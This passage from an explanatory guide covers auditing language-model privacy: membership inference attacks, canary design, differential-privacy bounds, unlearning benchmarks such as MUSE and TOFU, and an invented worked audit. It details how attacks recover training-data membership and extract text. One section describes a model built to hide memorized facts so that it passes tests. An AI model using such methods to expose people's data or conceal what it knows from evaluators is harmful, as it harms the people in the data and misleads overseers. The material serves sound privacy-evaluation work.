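5. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the target model trained on the record.

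Suppose Dana's record has an average loss of 2.4 in reference models that trained on it and 3.0 in those that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.5, the ratio is e³, so this loss is about 20 times as likely if the model trained on the record. A standard letter may have a loss of about 1.5 in both groups. Its ratio is close to 1, so its loss is not evidence for or against membership, even though it is lower than Dana's.

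To test a mitigation, the attacker has to apply it to the reference models as well. For unlearning, half of them train on Dana's record and then unlearn it, and the other half train without it. This also detects unlearning that goes too far. If unlearning raises the loss on her record to 5, an attack that checks only for low losses will classify the record as one the model never trained on. LiRA will classify it as a training record, because only models that unlearned the record have such a high loss.

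### Choosing how to score the attack

Researchers often summarize an attack with the AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. But an attacker needs to be confident about the person they want to expose, so the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate is usually more informative.

Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are patients whose records the clinic used for training. An attack with a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 50 patients and 495 other people, so only about 9% of the people it flags are patients. An attack with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags ten patients and about ten others, so about half of the people it flags are patients.

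*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that when LiRA labels a record as training data, the label goes from nearly always correct to correct much less often if training records are rare among the candidates and the models are well protected against overfitting. The records LiRA flags most strongly also vary from run to run. The paper therefore recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk, not to pick out a small group in a single run.

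### A defense that exposes one person and passes

Most evaluations report the attack's success over a whole dataset. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) identifies this as one of three common mistakes, along with using attacks that are weak or not adapted to the defense, and comparing the defense with a poorly tuned version of differential privacy. The paper's experiments used image classifiers, so the numbers don't apply to language models, but the reasoning behind the three criticisms does.

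To show how misleading an average can be, they invented a defense called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 if it is not. This completely exposes that person but reveals nothing about anyone else. If an evaluator tests any attack on a dataset D with |D| records, the result satisfies

true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + 1/|D|

With 50,000 records and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate is at most 0.102%, which is almost indistinguishable from guessing. Adding more records makes the defense look even better without protecting the person it exposes.

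Ordinary training produces a milder version of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. That was enough models to calculate a separate true-positive rate for each image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified only about 4% of the training images overall, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabeled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labeled "truck" or a boat on land.

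### Canaries that stand in for the most exposed record

Few testers can train 20,000 models. Aerni and colleagues found a way to estimate the risk to the most exposed record with far fewer, using canaries, which are records inserted into the training data on purpose. They gave 500 images random wrong labels and trained 64 models, each with a random half of these canaries. Testing every canary against every model gives 32,000 membership decisions, about 16,000 of which involve canaries the model had not seen. A false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false alarms, which is enough to measure.

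The measured true-positive rate depends heavily on the choice of canaries. Five hundred random images would have given about 4%, like the full dataset. Even the 500 most exposed real images gave only 63%, because the risk falls quickly after the first few. The mislabeled canaries came close to the 99.9% measured for the single most exposed image.

Good canaries must also affect each other as little as possible. If a tester inserts 500 pictures of boats on land, the model learns that boats can be on land, and none of the pictures is unusual any more. Random wrong labels avoid this because there is no pattern for the model to learn.

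### Five defenses tested again

Aerni and colleagues then tested five defenses, all without a formal guarantee, after tuning each for as much privacy as possible at an accuracy of at least 88%:

- HAMP trains the classifier to be less confident and then replaces its confidence scores with random ones that keep the categories in the same order.
- RelaxLoss reverses the training step whenever the loss becomes too low.
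- SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate them. For each image, the final model learns only from models that did not train on that image.
- Self-supervised learning first learns to represent images without using their labels. The researchers tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.
- Data-free distillation trains the final model only on synthetic images, which another network generates with the help of a model trained on the private data.

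The baseline was DP-SGD, the usual algorithm for differentially private training, with noise low enough for the classifier to remain accurate. The table shows true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with standard LiRA on ordinary images in the first column and the best attack on canaries chosen for each defense in the second.

| Defense | Ordinary images | Canaries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
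| None | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| Data-free distillation | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |

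Data-free distillation looked like the most private of the five defenses on ordinary images, but was the second-worst on canaries. Some researchers had argued that it protects privacy because the synthetic images don't look like the private ones. The attack identified 72.2% of the canaries, even though the final model was never trained on them or their wrong labels.

SELENA shows why testers have to adapt canaries to the defense. Ordinary mislabeled images gave a true-positive rate of only 13.8%. But SELENA protects each image separately, so a wrong label can leak through a similar image. When Aerni and colleagues mislabeled one image in each pair of duplicates, the rate rose to 52.7%. That was near the maximum, because the duplicate was in the training data only half of the time. When they always included a duplicate with the same wrong label, the rate reached 99.7%. A text mitigation that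 protects one copy of an email could fail in the same way if a reply quotes the email.

The most practically useful result is that a well-tuned DP-SGD model with medium accuracy leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the five defenses on canaries. None of the defenses' original evaluations had included a DP-SGD model with accuracy above 80%, which made the alternatives to DP-SGD look necessary. The DP-SGD model's formal guarantee was meaningless, with ε above 3,000, but its training still limited what it learned from unusual images.

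This advantage disappeared when Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for very high accuracy. It then leaked more than SELENA and was also less accurate. They suggest that classifying rare images correctly may require memorizing similar ones. The results also come from one dataset, and the figures for self-supervised learning assume that the attacker can use the part of the model that represents images. Still, anyone who proposes a mitigation without a formal guarantee should compare it with differentially private training tuned to the same accuracy.

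### Hiding the signal that an attack reads

Most membership inference attacks depend on a model's confidence scores. A defense can defeat them by disguising those scores, which hides memorization without changing what the model has learned. Researchers call this confidence masking.

HAMP, for example, randomizes a classifier's scores but still reveals which category the classifier preferred. Standard LiRA identified only 2.1% of ordinary training images against this defense. Aerni and colleagues made 18 shifted or mirrored versions of each image and recorded which ones the classifier got right. An attack using only this information identified almost three times as many training images as LiRA.

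The random scores did make the attack harder. When the researchers removed this part of HAMP, LiRA was more than twice as successful on canaries. But anyone who has the weights can remove it too.

A chat service that doesn't show its token probabilities creates the same problem for a tester. Panda, Tang and colleagues point out in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025) that other researchers have recovered these probabilities from services that did not display them. Showing only a short list of probable tokens is not a reliable defense either. Chen and Shokri's attack needs only the 20 most probable tokens, because the true token is often among the first five or ten. A mitigation should therefore pass a membership test that uses the full probabilities, even if users can't normally see them.

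### Attacks that detected dates instead of training

Many published membership attacks on language models seemed much more successful than they were. Training data is often secret, so researchers used old texts as likely training records and texts written after the model's release as unseen ones. Some attacks reached an AUC of about 0.8 on such collections. But old and new texts differ in their subjects and vocabulary, so a program can recognize a text about a recent event as new without querying the model.

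*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews eight earlier benchmarks, four of which separate training texts from unseen ones by date. WikiMIA, for example, compares Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023.

Shi and colleagues built a benchmark from the public training data of the OLMo 2 models. They matched the seen and unseen texts in length and vocabulary, and where possible in date and quality. They also rejected any supposedly unseen text if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences occurred in the training data. As a check, they trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups using only the words in each text. Its AUC was 0.50, so it did no better than chance.

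On this benchmark, the best of 15 attacks that need no labeled examples had an average AUC of 0.68. This attack, one of the simplest, compares the model's loss on a text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC of some attacks moved by up to 0.42, so a difference between the texts can affect the AUC more than membership does.

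The average of 0.68 also combines very different results. The same attack had an AUC of 0.59 on pretraining text and 0.78 on text from the later mid-training stage. The mid-training result was higher mainly because carefully selected mathematics problems were easy to detect.

Three other attacks learned from labeled examples, and the best of them, a version of CAMIA, also averaged 0.68. CAMIA, the method in Brave's post, tracks how the model's uncertainty changes from token to token. Brave reports that in a test on scientific papers with a model of 2.8 billion weights, the original version raised the true-positive rate from 20.11% to 32.00% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Shi and colleagues found that attacks trained on labeled examples did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, so a tester can't assume that such an attack will work equally well on medical letters.

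### What stronger attacks achieve

The attacks in OLMo-Detect don't train reference models, which are very expensive to train for large language models. To find out whether the lack of reference models explains the attacks' modest results, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 of them, with up to 1 billion weights, on ordinary web text and used 128 to attack each target model. They assigned texts to the training sets at random, so the attacks couldn't infer membership from a text's date or topic.

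Even then, the AUC stayed below 0.7 when a model trained on each text once and the amount of data suited its size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for one with about 1 billion. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%, so more computation would not have helped much.

Training repeatedly on the same data made the attack stronger. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. For a smaller model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through all the data and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. Developers often fine-tune for several passes on a small dataset, so the one-pass results probably understate the risk to a clinic's letters.

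An AUC of 0.6 doesn't show that every record is safe, for the same reason that 4% didn't show it for CIFAR-10. The texts that Hayes and colleagues found most exposed tended to be long and come late in training. But for many texts, the attack's decision was close to a coin flip and could change with the order of the training data, so one run of the attack can't reliably find the most exposed people in a dataset.

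### Better canaries for language models

Developers who test language models with canaries have often used random strings of tokens and concluded that their models memorize little. Panda and colleagues think the choice of canaries partly explains this conclusion. A model may memorize other text better than random strings, and attackers look for the text that is easiest to extract.

They built canaries by adding a one-token secret to an ordinary piece of text. The secret was a random token, the rarest token in the dataset, a token that rarely follows the one before it, the token that the model considered least likely, or a new token that appeared nowhere else. They fine-tuned models on conversations containing such canaries and ran the simple loss-threshold attack, with no reference models. The results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, at a false-positive rate of 1%, were:

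| Secret token | True-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Random | 4.2% |
| Least likely according to the model | 7.2% |
| Rarest in the dataset | 15.0% |
| Rarely follows the previous token | 19.2% |
| New | 49.6% |

The attack was the same in every row, so a developer who used random secrets would have missed most of the leakage that the new tokens revealed. However, a new token is an extreme case because the model learns about it only from the canaries, whereas Dana's phone number consists of ordinary digits. The first four rows are closer to real data, and even among those the best canaries raised the detection rate more than fourfold. The attack was much weaker for small models when training covered the whole text, as in pretraining, instead of only the secret.

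In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) looked for canaries that are unusual but still resemble real text. They sampled emails from a language model at a high temperature, which makes improbable words more common. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails plus 3,000 of these canaries and held out another 3,000 as matched controls.

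The best temperature for generating canaries depended on the attack. Very strange canaries, generated at a temperature of 3, were easiest to detect by membership inference. Extraction, where the model had to produce the last 10 tokens when given the first 50, worked best with temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5. Random tokens did worse than the very strange text unless they occurred 30 times. A tester who uses one kind of canary for both attacks may underestimate one of the risks.

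These canaries contain no private data, so developers can read them freely and repeat them to simulate information that appears in several records. In the main experiments, each canary appeared ten times, and together they replaced 6.4% of the training emails. Replacing that many emails is useful for research but could affect a product.

Mitchell and colleagues also used their canaries to test synthetic data, which some companies release instead of the model that generated it. They had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, trained a second model on those emails, and attacked the second model. They could still tell which canaries the first model had been trained on, though much less reliably than by attacking the first model directly.

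Adding canaries can change the result, as Aerni and colleagues' example of boats on land suggests. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) studies the same problem in language models, and how the text around a secret affects the measurement. If the test prompt contains the secret in some form, the model may answer correctly by copying or decoding the prompt instead of relying on memory.

Testers cannot insert canaries into the training data of a finished model. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, instead use random strings that are already in the training data, such as shortened web addresses and the long codes that software uses to identify files. A tester can generate any number of new strings in the same format and rank the real one among them, as in the conformal test. The new strings are nearly ideal controls because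 only chance determined which string ended up on the web.

To test an unlearning method this way, the tester can include documents with such strings among those the model has to forget, then check whether the model still assigns the real strings a higher probability than the alternatives. A good result would be only weak evidence that the method works on names and addresses, since a model may learn those more easily than a random code.

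### What differential privacy guarantees

A canary test measures how well one attack works on the chosen records. Differential privacy limits how well any attack can work on any record, including the most exposed one. In terms of membership inference, the guarantee is

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The rates are for one fixed record over repeated training runs, so a large dataset doesn't lower them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an ε of 2 limits the true-positive rate to about 0.74%, and an ε of 4 limits it to 5.5%. With an ε of 8, the formula gives almost 300%, so the guarantee rules out practically nothing at that false-positive rate. Name and shame fails for any reasonable ε, because its true-positive rate is 100% with no false positives.

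A tester can also use the formula in reverse to check a developer's claim:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

If an attack identifies 30% of canaries at a 1% false-positive rate, ε must be at least 3.4, ignoring sampling error. A developer who claimed an ε of 2 must have made a mistake in the code or the calculation.

Failing to contradict a claimed ε is weaker evidence than contradicting it. Panda and colleagues trained models with a claimed ε of 4 and used their new-token canaries to measure a lower bound on ε. Averaged over four experiments, the bound was 0.97 with these canaries and only 0.09 with random ones. The true value could be anywhere between about 1 and 4. The model saw each canary about 100 times, and when it saw each one only about once, the audit detected nothing. Mitchell and colleagues similarly found that their synthetic canaries sometimes leaked under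 differential privacy when all the older types gave weak results. They call a low measured leak "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private.

### What counts as one record

The guarantee protects whatever the developer defines as a record, which may not be a person or even a document. For *VaultGemma*, the guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. Google packed documents into these sequences, so one sequence may contain several short documents, and a long document may span several sequences. A medical file of 5,000 tokens would take up at least five records.

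Repetition has the same effect, and developers can cause it by sampling some sources more heavily than others. Google did this, so a single document could enter the training data up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. For a short document copied seven times, ε rises from 2 to 14. It also rises for a person whose address appears on many web pages, even if every page is different.

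The repeated passages that Diwan and colleagues extracted from VaultGemma therefore don't contradict the model's privacy guarantee. Google's report tests for leakage only by extraction, so the guarantee is its only evidence about whether membership can be inferred.

A developer can protect people better by treating everything about one person as a single record, but this requires knowing which texts concern that person and usually means adding more noise. The noise already makes models much less useful. Google describes VaultGemma as about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

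Many developers avoid much of this burden by applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning. That can protect the clinic's letters if they weren't also in the pretraining data. It doesn't protect anything the model memorized in pretraining, so anyone who calls such a model "differentially private" should state which data the guarantee covers.

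## Comparing with a model that never saw the data

Whichever attack testers use, the right target is the result they would get from a model that never saw the data, not a similarity score of zero. A model that never saw Dana Reyes's record would still answer a question about her phone number, usually with a wrong number in an ordinary format. If the treated model gives such numbers for strangers but a string of blanks for Dana, anyone who compares the answers can guess that the clinic trained on her record and then tried to hide it.

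Some overlap with the true text is normal even without memorization. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports ROUGE-L scores of 0.41 to 0.43 on the TOFU answers meant to be forgotten, for models that never trained on them. One unlearning method in the same comparison scored 0.02, but its model had also lost most of its general ability. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that repeated the word "always" after gradient ascent and scored almost zero for leakage.

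The treated model's score on a text should match the score of a model retrained without that text. A mitigation under-unlearns if the text still scores as more familiar under the treated model than under the retrained one, and over-unlearns if it scores as less familiar. Either difference reveals that the text was in the training data.

### Three measures from MUSE

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built the *MUSE* benchmark around this comparison. They fine-tuned one model with 7 billion weights on a forget set and a retain set, and another, the retrained model, on the retain set alone. Unlearning methods aim to make the first model behave like the retrained one. One version of the benchmark uses BBC articles newer than the underlying model, split at random into forget, retain and held-out sets. The other uses the Harry Potter books as the forget set.

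Two of the measures are averages over the forget set, on a scale from 0 to 100:

VerbMem = average ROUGE-L between the model's continuation of a text and the true continuation

KnowMem = average ROUGE between the model's answer to a question about a text and the true answer

Both inherit ROUGE's weaknesses. In another example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but the answer still contained the private detail. When *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) replaced ROUGE with a language model judge on a benchmark about celebrities, the ranking of the unlearning methods changed.

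The third measure uses membership inference:

PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

The attack, Min-K% Prob, scores a text by its least probable tokens. MUSE's AUC is the reverse of the one in the previous section. It is the chance that the attack rates a random text from the forget set as less likely to be training data than a random held-out text. A model that has clearly memorized the forget set has an AUC near 0, and one that assigns it abnormally low probabilities has an AUC near 1.

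Suppose the retrained model has an AUC of 0.48. Three unlearned models might then give these results:

| Outcome | AUC of the unlearned model | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Under-unlearning | 0.12 | −75% |
| Match | 0.49 | +2% |
| Over-unlearning | 0.84 | +75% |

Comparing with the retrained model instead of a fixed 0.5 corrects for differences between the two sets of texts that training did not cause. MUSE accepts values between −5% and +5%.

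PrivLeak can be near zero even when unlearning fails in two opposite ways. Suppose unlearning leaves half of the forget set more familiar to the model than every held-out text, and makes the other half less familiar than any of those texts. The AUC is then exactly 0.5 and PrivLeak is about +4%, which MUSE would accept, although an attacker could identify every text in the forget set. A tester should therefore also compare the full score distributions, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

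### MUSE's results and later work

Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods. The table shows results for five of them on the news articles. KnowMem on the retain set measures what the model still knows.

| Model | VerbMem | KnowMem | PrivLeak | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
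| Gradient ascent, plus training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, plus a KL penalty on the retain set | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1% | 44.8 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6% | 28.3 |

The task vector method overfits a copy of the model to the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in the weights. Who's Harry Potter also uses an overfitted copy, but lowers the probability of the tokens that the copy favors.

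Gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model on PrivLeak, but only by destroying the model, so that all text presumably scored as equally unfamiliar. Who's Harry Potter almost matched the retrained model on VerbMem, so a tester using only that measure would have judged it a success. Its PrivLeak corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98, meaning that in nearly every pair the forgotten article scored as less familiar than an article the model had never seen. No method matched the retrained model on all four measures. The damage to retained knowledge also grew when Lee and colleagues enlarged the forget set or made several unlearning requests in a row.

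Even MUSE counts a VerbMem or KnowMem score far below the retrained model's as success, and relies on PrivLeak to detect the overshoot. Later papers don't always report PrivLeak. *Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to refuse questions about Harry Potter. On the Books version of MUSE, its score for retained knowledge was 56.2, up from 46.3 for the method it built on. The paper evaluates forgetting, the quality of the refusals and retained knowledge. But a model that had never read the books would often attempt an answer, so consistent refusals can reveal what a model was trained to forget. *DUSK* (2025) kept PrivLeak, with a newer attack, and added a measure of whether unlearning changes how the model treats text it should keep.

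Leaving privacy out of a combined score can greatly change how methods rank. When Dorna and colleagues combined forgetting, privacy and utility in one score for eight methods, SimNPO came first and GradDiff last. Without privacy, GradDiff came first and SimNPO sixth. The ranking used the harmonic mean, which for the retrained model's forgetting (0.31) and utility (0.99) is only 0.47. Without privacy, six of the eight methods would have scored higher than the retrained model, even though they were meant to imitate it.

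### Testing the measures themselves

A tester can check a measure by applying it to models whose training history is known. Dorna and colleagues did this with 60 small models, half of which knew the facts about the invented authors. Some of that half learned the facts from questions and answers, others from paraphrases or biographies. The other half's training data included wrong answers and biographies of real celebrities, so a measure couldn't separate the groups just by recognizing a format. A measure's faithfulness is the share of pairs, with one model from each half, that it ranks correctly.

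The researchers then tested robustness on about 400 unlearned models. For each measure, they kept only models that remained useful and that the measure classified as having forgotten. The first test quantized these models to 4 bits:

quantization score = measure before quantization / measure after quantization, capped at 1

If the measure rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the score is 0.5. Quantization can't teach a model facts about invented authors, so the first reading must have missed something. The second test briefly trained the unlearned and retrained models on the forgotten facts:

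relearning score = retrained model's gain / unlearned model's gain, capped at 1

A low score means the unlearned model recovered faster than a model learning the facts for the first time. The table gives the results for eight of the 12 measures.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
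| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Probability of the original answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership inference (loss) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference (Min-K% Prob) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Exact memorization is the share of the answer's tokens that the model ranks as most likely when given all the earlier ones. The truth ratio compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a similar wrong one.

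There was no passing score, but extraction strength was the only measure to reach at least 0.65 on all three tests. The truth ratio was best at separating the two groups, but many models that had forgotten the facts by this measure quickly relearned them. Membership inference, on which PrivLeak depends, also separated the groups well, but its results often changed after quantization. It is therefore good for finding remaining traces but unreliable for showing that none remain. All these results come from one benchmark and one model with 1 billion weights.

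Also, none of the 60 models had been built to hide facts it knew. Yang and Yeung (2026) added such models in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They taught invented facts to nine small open models, using several random seeds for a total of 45 cases. For each case, they trained a reference model without the facts to be forgotten. Their main test measures how far the probabilities of those facts have moved from the base model, and compares this with the shift for a set of never-learned facts. It rejected the model that still knew the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44.

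The researchers then made a model that lowers the raw score of each forgotten answer by 10 just before the output, which divides the answer's odds by about 22,000. In 12 of the 45 cases, this model passed every test that didn't train it further. A measure that works on models that weren't built to hide memorization may therefore still miss memorization that is deliberately hidden.

Yang and Yeung also found that a test can use too few facts to reject any model. With four forgotten facts and four never-learned ones, there are only 70 ways to divide the ranking between the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 1.4%. In most cases they compared 20 unlearned models at once, which required a p-value of 0.25% or less. The test rejected none of their 820 unlearned models. With 16 never-learned facts, the smallest possible p-value fell to 0.02%, and the same test rejected 498.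 Adding never-learned facts takes little work, because no model has to train on them.

### Disputes over the comparison

Even with a retrained model, evaluators must choose which of its outputs to compare. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, examined TOFU's Forget Quality, which compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models using a paraphrase of each correct answer. They reported it as the base-10 logarithm of a p-value, where 0 is a perfect match. Gradient ascent improved it from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still repeated some of the original answers word for word. When they used the original answers instead of paraphrases, the value dropped to −31.05. Even the score of −5.03 is a p-value of about 1 in 100,000, which still clearly indicates a mismatch, so it would be a mistake to read the improvement as forgetting.

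Their alternative, FADE, doesn't depend on fixed answers. Each model generates 100 answers per question, and the tester computes how probable the other model finds them:

FADE = average of log(P_retrained / P_unlearned) over the retrained model's answers + average of log(P_unlearned / P_retrained) over the unlearned model's answers

FADE is zero if the unlearned and retrained models behave identically. On TOFU, many methods left the model further from the retrained one than it was before unlearning. This is strong evidence against claims that these methods imitate retraining, but it doesn't show that the models leak the data, because a model that writes nonsense is also very far from the retrained one and may reveal none of the answers.

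How closely an unlearned model matches the reference can also depend on how the questions are worded. Yang and Yeung selected unlearned models that closely matched the reference on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. On new paraphrases, these models still assigned much higher probability to the forgotten facts than to facts they had never learned. The difference was 2.82 nats (a unit of log probability), or a factor of about 17 in probability. A tester should therefore hold out some phrasings too.

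Results also vary from one retrained model to another. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining, results for individual facts commonly shifted by up to 0.93 nats, a factor of 2.5, and by more in some model families. Smaller differences between an unlearned and a retrained model therefore mean little. Yang and Yeung also applied their own pass marks to the retrained model, including fixed limits of 0.5 nats on damage to retained facts and on how far the model ended up from the original after relearning. The retrained model met all the criteria in only one of the 45 cases. Any tester can check pass marks this way, and one that the retrained model fails is too strict. It is better to retrain several models and set the limit from the spread of their results.

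*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) challenges the goal of matching a retrained model. Developers usually train a model in stages, and the paper shows that the order of the stages affects how the model responds to unlearning. A method that uses only the forget set, and not this history, can't match retraining for every model, so success on one model doesn't show that the method will work on another. The comparison is still useful, because the tester can retrain with the same stages in the same order and measure how far the method falls short.

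A fine-tuning test on TOFU can also teach a model what it seems to recover. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* took a model released before TOFU existed and fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about the others, although the authors were supposed to be unrelated. The paper recommends tests that add as little information as possible. Giving the retrained model the same fine-tuning, as in the earlier clinic example, also addresses this problem.

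### When retraining costs too much

Most evaluations use proxies because retraining is expensive, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes, but the expense is prohibitive mainly when the text was in the pretraining data. If a clinic used its records only to fine-tune an existing model, it can inexpensively repeat the fine-tuning without Dana's record, as the MUSE experiments did with news articles. Similarly, a developer who saved a copy of the model from before a text first appeared in training can resume training from that copy without the text. In both cases, the comparison is valid only if the earlier training data contained no other copy of the text.

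Otherwise, the developer can train small replicas of the model, with and without the protected text, and apply the mitigation to the replica trained on it. A leak in the replica is a clear warning, but finding no leak is much weaker evidence that the mitigation works on the full model. Larger models memorize more, and settings that work on a small model may be too weak or too destructive on a large one.

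If the model is still in training, testers can also insert some canaries and hold out others as controls. The controls can't show how the model would have behaved without the mitigation. If unlearning makes every record that resembles a canary improbable, the inserted canaries and the controls may look alike even though the model is badly damaged.

Model suites such as *Hubble* already include both models needed for the comparison, since each of the main models trained with inserted texts has a standard counterpart trained without them. The project used about 200,000 GPU hours, but anyone can download the models.

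Wei and colleagues tested unlearning by trying to make an 8-billion-parameter model forget half of the texts that had appeared 256 times in its training data. Ideally, the model would then perform like the standard model on that half and as it did before on everything else. None of the three methods achieved this. All of them brought the model closer to the standard one on the texts it was meant to forget, but they also damaged its memorization of the half it was meant to keep. This damage might not show up on a benchmark whose retain set looks quite different from its forget set.

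Hubble's standard models were trained on none of the inserted texts, including those that the unlearned model should keep, so they are not exact retrained models for such a request. Heavy repetition also makes these texts a poor guide to a private email that occurs once. A simple membership attack on the same model had an AUC of 1.0 for biographies inserted 64 times but only 0.54 for those inserted once, which left hardly any measurable signal for unlearning to remove. The models were also trained on at most 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. Above all, a suite tests a method on somebody else's model, so it can show that the method fails under known conditions but not that a particular company's model has forgotten a particular text.

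Some tests don't need a retrained model. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, pick out the tokens that carry the information and use a validation set to correct for bias in the model's confidence in them. Yang and Yeung's comparison with never-learned facts needs only the base model. Such tests are useful for rejecting mitigations, but of the 322 unlearned models that passed Yang and Yeung's test, only 28% treated the forgotten facts like never-learned ones to within the variation between retraining runs.

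## A worked audit, from claim to verdict

An evaluator who combines these measures, attacks and comparisons has to set their order and the rules for interpreting them before seeing any results. The audit below, including its numbers, is invented. A health company trains a language model partly on doctors' letters, and two of its teams develop separate mitigations, A and B, to stop the model from leaking the letters.

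### The claims and the materials

The company wants to offer the model as a chat service now and publish the weights later, so it makes two claims:

- **Service claim:** somebody who knows the first 50 tokens of a letter and draws up to 1,000 samples is no more likely to obtain the next 50 tokens than if the model had never seen the letter.
- **Weights claim:** the same is true of somebody who downloads the model and fine-tunes it lightly on similar letters. This person also can't tell whether a given letter was in the training data.

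Before training, the company drew 2,000 letters at random from its archive. It put 1,000 of them, the protected letters, into the training data and kept the other 1,000 out as matched controls. The testers also wrote 1,400 canary letters, of which 400 went into the training data. The developers protect these 400 like any other letter, without knowing which letters are canaries. Retraining the full model would cost too much, so the company trains two small replicas, one with the protected letters and one without.

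The audit then goes through seven steps:

1. The developers finish the mitigation and hand over a fixed copy of the treated model.
2. The testers run every attack on the original model, to check that the attacks work.
3. They repeat the developers' own test, which counts exact copies under greedy decoding.
4. They run the held-out tests on the protected letters, the controls and the canaries.
5. They apply the mitigation to the replica that trained on the letters and compare it with the retrained replica.
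6. They check that the treated model is still useful.
7. They apply verdict rules that they wrote down at the start.

Under these rules, a mitigation fails a claim if the protected letters leak significantly more than the controls on any test the claim covers. It passes if, on every such test, the upper end of the 95% interval for the leak rate is below 1%, or below 3% for canaries. Any other result is inconclusive.

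### The results

The table shows the share of protected letters that each model leaked. An output is a near copy if it is within five token edits of the true text, and the two tests after the near-copy test also count near copies. The control rates were about the same for all three models.

| Test | Original | Mitigation A | Mitigation B | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, greedy decoding | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
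| Exact or near copy, greedy decoding | 17% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Leak within 1,000 samples | 31% | 7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Leak within 1,000 samples, after light fine-tuning | 36% | 9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Canaries detected at a 1% false-positive rate | 62% | 35% | 1% | 1% |
| Accuracy on a general benchmark | 61.5% | 61.0% | 60.8% | – |

For the fine-tuning test, the testers used 100 further letters from each group, none of them among the 2,000 under test.

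### Mitigation A

A fails both claims, even though it looked as good as B on the company's own test. Within 1,000 samples, its model leaks 70 protected letters and two controls. The 95% interval is about 5.5% to 8.8% for the protected letters and 0.02% to 0.7% for the controls, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

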